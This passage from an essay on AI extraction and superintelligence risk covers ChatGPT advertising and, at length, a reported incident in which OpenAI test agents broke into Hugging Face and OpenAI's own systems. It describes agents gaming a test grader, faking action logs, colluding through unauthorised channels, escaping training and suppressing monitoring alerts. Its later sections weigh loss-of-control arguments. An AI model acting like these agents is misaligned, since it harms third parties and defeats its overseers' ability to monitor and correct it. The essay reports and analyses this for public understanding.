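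OpenAI's employees have shown that they can make the company reverse a decision. In November 2023 more than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave after the board dismissed Altman, and he returned within days. Advertising has not provoked a comparable revolt. Zoë Hitzig, an economist who worked there as a researcher, resigned when the ads test began, but the test went ahead. She wrote in the New York Times that the first ads would probably follow OpenAI's principles, but that the company was creating strong incentives to override them later. Employees waiting to sell valuable shares may be especially reluctant to criticize a new source of revenue.

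### What users gain

Any loss from advertising has to be set against a large benefit. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated the consumer surplus from generative AI, which is what users would pay for it less what they do pay. Many people pay nothing, so the two economists asked Americans how much money they would want for giving up these tools for a month. The average among users was $98:

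$98 a month × 12 months × 82 million users ≈ $97 billion in 2024

Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the figure at $172 billion a year by early 2026. Both estimates are rough, because people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and someone who actually gave up a tool for a month might miss it less than expected. The question also covered all generative AI. A person who lost only ChatGPT could switch to Gemini, so ChatGPT's contribution is smaller than its share of use suggests.

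Even if the estimate is several times too high, users gain far more than OpenAI earns from showing them ads, at least in the United States. This is strong evidence against describing ChatGPT today as mainly a way to extract value from its users. It is weaker evidence about the future, because Doctorow expects users to gain in a platform's early years, and the surveys came before most of the advertising.

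### Which stage ChatGPT has reached

ChatGPT seems to be at the end of the first stage. Users get a valuable service below cost, and there is no evidence that OpenAI has made answers worse to benefit advertisers. But OpenAI already has most of what the second stage would need, including the auction, the use of past chats and many business customers who want more sales.

| | Late 2026 | Sign of the second stage |
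|---|---|---|
| Answers | Separate from ads, according to OpenAI | ChatGPT recommends firms more often once they advertise |
| Refusing ads on the Free plan | Costs some daily messages | OpenAI ends the option or makes the limit much tighter |
| Plus and Pro plans | No ads | Ads appear |
| Health and politics | Excluded | Ads appear near these topics |

The first sign matters most, and outside researchers could look for it without OpenAI's help. They could ask ChatGPT the same few thousand shopping questions every month and record which brands it recommends. Thousands of brands have begun to advertise there, so the researchers could compare how often ChatGPT recommends new advertisers before and after they start advertising, and whether similar brands that don't advertise see the same change.

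A firm that starts advertising may also have launched a better product, which would give ChatGPT a legitimate reason to recommend it more often. Asking the same questions from a Plus account would help to distinguish this from advertising bias, because ChatGPT should recommend a better product just as often to users who see no ads. This check would fail if OpenAI used the same biased answers on every plan.

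In the third stage, advertisers would pay more for each sale and be unable to leave because their customers would rely on ChatGPT to find them. OpenAI is still trying to attract advertisers. It has cut its ad prices, and in November it emerged that two outside firms, Magnite and PubMatic, would help sell the space it couldn't fill itself, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sumó a Magnite y PubMatic para vender los anuncios de ChatGPT* (2026).

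## The Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents

The AI systems in the cases so far mostly did what their owners had set them to do, or made mistakes while doing it. In July 2026 several hundred OpenAI agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack at the time.

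### The attack and its discovery

The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control.

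About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its safeguards against hacking switched off for these agents.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent leaving messages and using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team responds to an outage that agents caused, and tests later resume |
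| 8 July | Agents start exchanging messages again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has broken in |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and discloses its role |

According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI did not end the attack. Wijk and colleagues attribute the drop in activity from 12 July to many agents reaching the end of their runs and the others finding nothing useful. From 13 July agents also attacked OpenAI's own networks, and on 19 July, the day of the security alert, they gained full administrator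 access to a research cluster.

The known damage was modest. Hugging Face traced about 17,600 actions and said the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets that seemed related to the test, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents also obtained credentials for the company's internal messaging and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said the agents had stolen nothing critical. But when his staff investigated, the first AI models they tried refused to analyse the attack because of their safety rules, so the staff used an open-weight model instead, ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports.

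### What the agents were apparently trying to do

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would score them. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected a grader to check their records and fail any agent that had cheated, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about the grader. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues' explanation is probably better because they had access to the agents' written reasoning.

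The agents had misunderstood the test. OpenAI's version checked only the answer, so the whole attack did nothing for their scores.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents also ran small tests of faking the records of their own actions. The fakes seem to have been meant to fool the automated grader rather than people, though the same methods might work on people too.

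OpenAI's explanation in August started with "reward hacking", in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. Training rewards cheating if it scores well, as it rewarded GPT-4o's flattery. OpenAI found that training had reinforced attempts to get round the rules, which became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. It also blamed the agents' persistence at impossible tasks, their unauthorised communication, and their habit of adopting each other's goals.

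OpenAI also described its own precautions as inadequate. It had not applied its usual monitoring to these tests. The monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. When OpenAI later reran the test with the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack computer systems could drop more than a hundredfold. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment (how well a system's aims match its makers' intentions) as of security.

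### How much outsiders could check

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI chose the dates they would examine, agreed with them on seven questions, and could remove confidential information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They couldn't question the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. The agreement didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the behaviour arose in training.

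The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. Hugging Face's reconstruction supports the basic story, but investigators can study the agents' motives only in OpenAI's records. According to The Decoder, METR has called for fuller investigations that could trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and test whether a company's remedies work, and thinks they could take weeks or months.

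### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's tests

An earlier break-in took longer to come to light. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's universal public health insurance, and retrieved non-public files. According to emails released to parliament and reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had identified the incident by 12 August but told the Australian agency only on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, in an email to an inbox for public tip-offs. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days later.

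OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and said staff had treated the break-in as a technical matter. He also said OpenAI had reported a more recent break-in to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie"*.

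The problem isn't limited to OpenAI. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. At the Sydney hearing Dave Orr, who is responsible for safeguards at Anthropic, said the company had searched hundreds of millions of records for break-ins like the Australian one and found none. Outsiders have to rely on the company's account, as they do with OpenAI's review.

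### Pauses, a shelved release and a lawsuit

In August OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models and moved staff to safety work. Heath (2026) reported the pause on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold longer.

On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another research model escaped during training and used an outside chatbot. California's attorney general says that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its systems. They found new ways to do so, which OpenAI says it fixed before training resumed on 1 October.

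OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its flagship model. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, cites the model as one the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and requires a safety review before each new stage.

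These steps are expensive for a company losing billions of dollars a quarter, and they show that people could still stop the work. It is less clear whether the repairs are good enough. METR and Redwood reported on 22 October that an earlier review had found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

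Fifteen American states demanded information from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and withheld records from investigators. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. Not all of these incidents were successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging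 Face Hack* (2026).

In its lawsuit, California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total penalty would be $400,000, which OpenAI earned from ChatGPT ads in under four hours at the August rate. A court could count violations differently and reach a much higher total. As with Cruise, an order to change how the company works would probably matter more than the fine. California is also asking for such an order and for any profits from the risky practices.

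An Australian parliamentary committee recommended independent safety audits, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. In November the government accepted all the recommendations of its own review, including compulsory incident reports and a regulator that can impose penalties. It plans to introduce a law in 2027. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies can still choose whether to disclose such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a duty to report them.

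### Unauthorised aims or unsafe tests

People who fear loss of control reason roughly as follows. A company trains a system to score well, but a high score is not exactly what the company wants. Access, information and allies help with almost any aim, so a capable system tends to seek them even if nobody asks it to, and if it is capable enough, people can't stop it.

The July agents' behavior matches every step of this argument except the last. OpenAI observed some of them drop their own tasks to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Others risked failing their tasks to run experiments for the group. An investigator, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

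None of these agents was a superintelligence. They misread the test, got in each other's way, and left more than 70,000 messages and files for investigators to study. OpenAI could stop them once it knew what they were doing, so this was not a full loss of control. But that ability was of little use until OpenAI knew it needed to act, and the agents had been exchanging messages for 11 days before it began to stop them.

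Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who rejects the story of rogue AI and blames a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". On this reading, OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, removed their safeguards, left the monitors off, and continued after its staff saw warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several of these signs. Like the woman whom the Cruise car dragged, Hugging Face and Australian officials had to deal with the consequences of experiments they never agreed to.

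A firm that considers only its own interests pays for a safeguard when:

cost of the safeguard < fall in the chance of an accident × the firm's own loss from it

Suppose, using invented figures, that monitoring costs $1 million and cuts the chance of an accident by 5 percentage points. The accident would cost the firm $10 million and outsiders $30 million. Monitoring prevents an average loss of $2 million, but only $0.5 million of that is the firm's, so the firm does without it. This is the extraction critics' complaint about unaccountable companies, because the firm saves money by exposing other people to a risk. OpenAI may well have lost more from the delays and the lawsuit than it saved, in which case its saving would not be extraction.

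The main facts fit both readings.

| Fact | As unauthorised aims | As unsafe testing |
|---|---|---|
| Many tasks were impossible | Agents cheated instead of stopping | OpenAI set the tasks and had rewarded cheating |
| Agents knew the attack was out of scope | Instructions did not restrain them | OpenAI had removed other restraints |
| OpenAI took days to notice | Agents can act faster than people supervise them | OpenAI had not turned on its monitors |

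The readings are compatible. A careless company with weak agents would have had some failed tests and perhaps an outage, while good supervision might have kept capable agents from ever reaching Hugging Face.

If careless testing is the whole explanation, break-ins should become rare once companies use the safeguards they already have. The hundredfold drop under ChatGPT's usual controls supports this. The escape on 20 September counts somewhat against it, because OpenAI had already tightened its security. So does OpenAI's October report, which California cites, that agents used inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. If escapes per million test runs keep rising as models improve, even under strict supervision, the fear of losing control will look much better founded. Outsiders can't calculate that rate unless companies disclose every escape and how many tests they run.

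## Whether extraction is a reason to dismiss superintelligence

A critic can accept all the cases so far, from Air Canada's chatbot to the break-in at Hugging Face, and still believe, as Doctorow does, that superintelligence is a story AI companies tell to sell software. Whether the cases support him depends on which part of the argument for the danger of superintelligence they weaken, if any.

### Four claims about losing control

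People who fear loss of control usually rely on four claims:

- AI systems keep getting more capable until they outdo people at most intellectual work.
- Such systems act on goals, meaning that they choose actions that bring about some result.
- Some of their goals differ from what people want.
- People fail to correct or stop them in time.

The danger needs all four, so its probability is a product:

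chance of losing control = chance of growth × chance of goals, given growth × chance of wrong goals, given both × chance that correction fails, given all three

Someone who puts these at 80%, 80%, 50% and 25% should put the danger at 8%. Someone who agrees except that they give the failure of correction a 1% chance should put the danger at about 0.3%. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did a similar calculation with six premises and got about 5% by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%. A doubter needs to show only that one premise is very unlikely, but showing that it is uncertain isn't enough, because that can still leave a risk of several per cent.

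Bengio defends all four claims. He argues that AI would have to match only the ability of the best AI researchers, not every human ability. A company could run hundreds of thousands of copies of such a system day and night, and the copies would speed up work on their successors. As for goals, companies already sell agents that pursue whatever task a customer sets.

Those goals can go wrong because developers don't write a system's behaviour line by line. They design how it learns, then instruct it in ordinary language. If the system can't easily reach its goal while following a safety rule, it may find a reading of the rule that satisfies the words but defeats the purpose, as corporate lawyers might. A more capable system would find more such readings. Correction could fail because a system can't reach its goal once people switch it off, so it has a reason to stop them from doing so. Bengio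 adds that some people might deliberately give an AI the goal of preserving itself.

### The horse and the locomotive

Doctorow denies that capabilities can grow that far with present methods. In *Full Employment*, Doctorow (2020) wrote that he saw no path from machine learning to general AI, any more than from horse-breeding to the internal combustion engine. *The Reverse Centaur's Guide* repeats the analogy with a locomotive in place of the engine. In *Past Performance is Not Indicative of Future Results*, Doctorow (2020) explained that machine learning is a "statistical inference tool". For example, a phone registers that its owner usually types "darling" after "hey" and learns to suggest it.

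He is right that breeders can select for speed for centuries and still get a horse, because muscle and bone limit what selection can achieve. But the comparison only holds if statistical learning has a similar limit somewhere below general intelligence, and nobody has found one. A program that predicts the last line of a proof will do better if it can work out the mathematics. Since 2020, developers have also started rewarding models for correct answers and finished tasks, in addition to training them to predict text.

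If the method were close to its limit, progress should be slowing even as companies spend more. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single Capabilities Index. Its pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) give scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 (March 2023), 150 for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 167 for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). The gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch has measured since 2024, so there is no sign of a limit yet. However, nobody knows what score a superintelligence would get, or whether the tests measure the abilities it would need.

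METR uses a unit that is easier to picture. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. This "time horizon" was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5 in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), though METR later cut recent values by up to 20%. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say in May 2026 only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, because its tasks are too short to measure more. Recent estimates of the doubling time are around four months:

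months until a longer horizon = doubling time × log₂(longer horizon ÷ present horizon)

Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes about 3.4 doublings, or a little over a year at that rate. At the slower rate of 2019–2025, when the horizon doubled about every seven months, it takes two years. But a system with a one-month horizon would still fail half of its month-long tasks, which limits its usefulness, and METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Getting from usually succeeding to reliably succeeding can take longer than all the earlier progress, as it did with driverless cars.

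Research on AI itself matters most for Bengio's argument about copies. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It used its own models to make the ratings. Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace. A simple formula explains why the two findings are compatible:

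greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the work that AI does)

Even if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly, the remaining 74% would still take people as long as before, so the company could work at most 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace requires AI to take over at least half the work. If AI took over 90%, the company could work up to ten times as fast, so a small speedup now is weak evidence that later speedups will be small.

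Forecasters expect a longer wait than these trends suggest. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. The median expert's date for AGI was 2050, and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, said 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' median chance of that was 80%, so someone who holds both of their median views gives AGI about a 40% chance by 2050. The survey's definition of AGI is demanding, since the system has to beat nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is mainly not physical. An easier definition produces earlier dates. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute mentions a forecasting question about "human-machine intelligence parity" that depends only on exams in mathematics, physics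 and computer science. Forecasters gave that a 95% chance by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI research may be progressing more slowly than it appears. Researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and for decades they neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems. Most still rely on the transformer, a design from 2017. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which founded the field, hoped that ten people could make significant progress in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the field to mountaineers who keep reaching a false summit. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a year for superintelligence, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is out of reach. Bengio points out that most AI researchers,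 himself included, had expected ChatGPT's abilities to take decades to achieve.

### Warnings from companies that sell AI

On Pluralistic, Doctorow calls worry about intelligent AI "at worst a cynical marketing ploy". Such a ploy could work on both employers and investors. An employer who believes that software will soon outthink everybody may not check whether it can do a routine task, such as answering the telephone, this year. An investor with the same belief may pay more for shares in the company developing it, as GM is supposed to have hoped investors would with Cruise.

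A motive affects how much a warning should count as evidence. In terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it isn't)

If a laboratory would warn the public whether or not the danger is real, the fraction is 1 and the warning isn't evidence either way, so people should ignore it and look at the other evidence. The warning would be a reason to doubt the danger only if laboratories were more likely to warn when there was nothing to fear. Doctorow can therefore dismiss Sam Altman's testimony, but doing so gives no reason to reject any of the four claims.

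A warning deserves more weight if it costs the company money, because a company is less likely to give such a warning insincerely. Suppose a company would issue one with 80% probability if the danger were real and 20% if it weren't. The warning is then four times as likely if the danger is real, so someone who initially put the probability of danger at 10% should raise it to about 31%.

The laboratories' record is mixed. OpenAI lost time and sales through its pauses and its shelved model, but after the break-ins it also had lawsuits and angry governments to consider. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The change supports Doctorow's suspicion that the warnings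 weaken when acting on them becomes expensive.

Talk of danger hasn't frightened investors away either. Two months after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, it was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, Reuters reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Its revenue had also grown quickly, so the higher valuation doesn't show that a reputation for dangerous power is worth money.

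Many people who warn about superintelligence have no chatbot to sell, and others have financial reasons to play the danger down. Bengio notes that calls to speed up AI often come from very rich individuals and from companies that lobby against regulation. Rejecting every claim that somebody profits from would mean rejecting theirs too. If anything, evidence of extraction should raise the estimate for failed correction. Bengio cites the fossil-fuel industry and the drug thalidomide as cases where profit conflicted with public safety. A company that leaves customers to bear the consequences of its mistakes might do the same with a mistake in the laboratory.

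### Pascal's wager at 1% and at one in a billion

In the 17th century Blaise Pascal argued that a rational person should bet on God, because a believer who is wrong loses a few pleasures, while one who is right gains eternity. Since the prize is infinite, any probability above zero justifies the bet. The argument is flawed because it works equally well for every other religion and for any invented threat. Doctorow thought of Pascal's argument after the debate in Montreal, where Bengio had insisted several times that the mere possibility of disaster made it irresponsible not to act.

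Bengio had answered the comparison to Pascal's wager before that debate. In a survey from December 2023, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause harm on the scale of extinction, and Bengio says 5% is too high for the comparison to hold. His argument also doesn't depend on the loss being infinite.

Suppose a safety programme costs $100 billion and cuts the chance that AI kills all eight billion people by a tenth. Whether the programme is worth the money depends heavily on how large that chance was to begin with.

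| Chance of extinction | Average deaths | Average lives saved | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 8 million | $12,500 |
| One in a billion | 8 | 0.8 | $125 billion |

American agencies often accept safety rules that cost around $10 million for each life saved. By that standard, the programme breaks even at a probability of about one in 80,000, so it is easily worth the money at 1% and far too expensive at one in a billion. Counting a quadrillion possible future people would bring the cost at one in a billion down to $1 million per life, but that argument resembles Pascal's, since a large enough imagined population can justify anything. At 1%, the programme is worth its cost even if we count only people alive today.

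Most published estimates are far above one in 80,000. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such numbers mean little. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck, but AI risk has neither a record nor a precise model, so estimates differ by orders of magnitude. The programme's effect on the risk is just as uncertain, and the programme might even increase it. This objection is better than the comparison to Pascal's wager, because it applies whatever the probability is.

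Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show it. They think AI takeover is like the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and better measurements settled the matter. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, since it depends on decisions that people haven't yet made. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), an online reply to their essay, compares AI takeover to nuclear war instead, because the outcome depends on billions of choices about how to use AI.

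Both comparisons are partly true. Research could show whether a training method produces deceptive systems, but not who will use the method carelessly. The classification matters less than it seems, though, because astronomers were right to keep tracking an asteroid that might have posed no danger.

### How believers would know that they had lost

Doctorow asks of the wager, "how do you know when you've lost?" By his count, people have spent more than $1.4 trillion pursuing superintelligence, and Altman wants another $2–3 trillion. Musk wants satellites around the sun to power it. Doctorow expects that no failure will count as final, because believers can always say they need a bigger computer.

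The question is aimed at two groups of people who want opposite things. Those who are trying to build superintelligence may indeed spend without end. Those who fear it would mostly be delighted if the spending stopped. But they too should be able to say what would change their minds, and the answer can be gradual. Suppose Bengio's supporters give a 60% chance that present methods lead to superintelligence, and say that if they do, it will probably (70%) come within ten years. If ten years pass without it:

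new estimate = (60% × 30%) ÷ (60% × 30% + 40%) ≈ 31%

They would have lost about half their confidence, and another decade without the predicted event would lower it further. This only works if they state their numbers beforehand and keep to them. They could also name an earlier sign, such as a capabilities index that stays flat for three years while spending grows.

Narayanan and Kapoor have published predictions that could test their view. They predict that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think that chance limits success at these tasks and that skilled people are already close to the limit.

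The prediction about forecasting looks doubtful. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites estimates by the Forecasting Research Institute that language models have overtaken the median member of the public, trail superforecasters by about 20%, and will catch up by mid-2027 if the trend continues. The evidence on persuasion is harder to judge. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI beat debating champions and was nearly three times as good as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to such tests because people often give to charity willingly. Nobody has refuted their narrower claim, but it would help if they said what experiment could refute it.

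### Whether the warnings crowd out present harms

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (2024) examines the editorial and quotes a Washington Post piece in which critics said the warnings of doomsday sounded more like religion than research. These critics, like Doctorow, think that fear of superintelligence uses up attention that people harmed by AI need now.

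Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether this happens to newspaper readers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits. A control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in writing quality.

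Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later experiments they also rated how likely it was within ten years and how large the impact would be. The headlines about extinction raised the rating of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms:

| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of present harms | February | May | June |
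|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The fall of 0.42 is the only result that supports the critics. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some differences will look real by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed the usual standard of significance, and the larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. Of the other figures in the table, only the rise of 0.18 remained significant after the correction. In all groups, people thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

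This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people less concerned about biased algorithms. It is much weaker evidence about the effect on money or lawmakers' time. A participant can rate every harm 9 out of 10, but a committee with ten hours for hearings has to divide that time among them. Participants also gave their ratings right after reading a few headlines, while the critics complain about years of coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claims no more than the evidence supports, which is that the discussion of long-term risk is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

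Even in a legislature, the danger could take a share of the attention and still leave present harms with more of it:

hours for present harms = total hours on AI × share for present harms

Warnings about extinction could reduce the share of lawmakers' attention that goes to present harms and still increase the time spent on them. Suppose lawmakers spend 10 hours a year on AI, all of it on present harms. The warnings then raise the total to 30 hours, and 40% of that time goes to extinction risk. Present harms now get 18 hours, even though their share has fallen from 100% to 60%. If the total had stayed at 10 hours, they would have got only 6. Researchers could find out which case is closer to what happened, a growing total or a fixed one, by counting hearings, grants and enforcement staff before and after the warnings became prominent in 2023.

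Bengio thinks the quarrel itself does more damage. He says that nobody asks campaigners to stop discussing climate change for the sake of child labourers, and that both camps want governments to supervise companies that would prefer not to be supervised. Doctorow also proposes cooperation. He and Bengio both want open, auditable "international digital public goods", so he suggests they build them now to weaken today's technology companies. If superintelligence, which he calls the "evil god", is still a threat after that, he promises to help fight it. Their projects do overlap, but Doctorow's offer depends on the companies losing power before superintelligence arrives, and Bengio has no reason to assume they will.

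### What 272 experts feared

AI risk experts don't divide neatly into the two camps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, conducted between September and November 2025. In a Delphi survey, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", covered harms such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

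| Average chance of catastrophe by 2030 | No new safeguards | Practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception and cyberattack | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power and wealth | 18% | 11% |
| AI whose goals conflict with people's | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Extraction belongs mostly under concentrated power, and loss of control mostly under dangerous capabilities and conflicting goals. The experts rated all of these as serious. They expected practical safeguards to roughly halve the chance of catastrophe from conflicting goals, to 9%, but to leave the chance from inequality and unemployment at 11%. When Saeri and colleagues asked everyone to name their top three concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and concentrated power second with 23.5%.

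The percentages deserve less trust than the ranking. Some of the experts had volunteered for the survey, and people who worry about AI are more likely to volunteer. Apart from the question about top concerns, each rated only the risks in their own field, so the rows of the table come from partly different groups. The definition of catastrophe is also loose, since a stock-market crash could cost $100 billion without threatening civilisation. Earlier forecasting tournaments required 800 million deaths and produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. (The survey's funder was Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the bank that apologised over its voice bot. Saeri and colleagues say it reviewed the design but did not influence the results.)

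### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor give the most thorough argument for rejecting the fear of superintelligence without denying progress. They accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but doubt that capability has to bring power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that people lose control only if AI systems gain power as they become more capable, and people then can't correct that power. Those who fear superintelligence think this growth in power is nearly impossible to prevent, so they try to give powerful systems the right goals, while Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the systems from gaining power.

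They expect people to manage this because people will have AI too. Humans are powerful because of their tools, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than a person using AI. Machines win outright at chess, where speed is decisive, but few jobs are like that. Where superhuman speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers give the fast part to a narrow automatic system and keep people in charge of the whole system.

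Narayanan and Kapoor also think companies will weed out dangerous systems long before trusting them with anything important. In their example, someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it steals them or ignores traffic laws, its owner shuts it down and has it redesigned rather than putting it in charge of a factory. A smarter system might behave well until it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as an engineering problem, since developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AI to detect deception.

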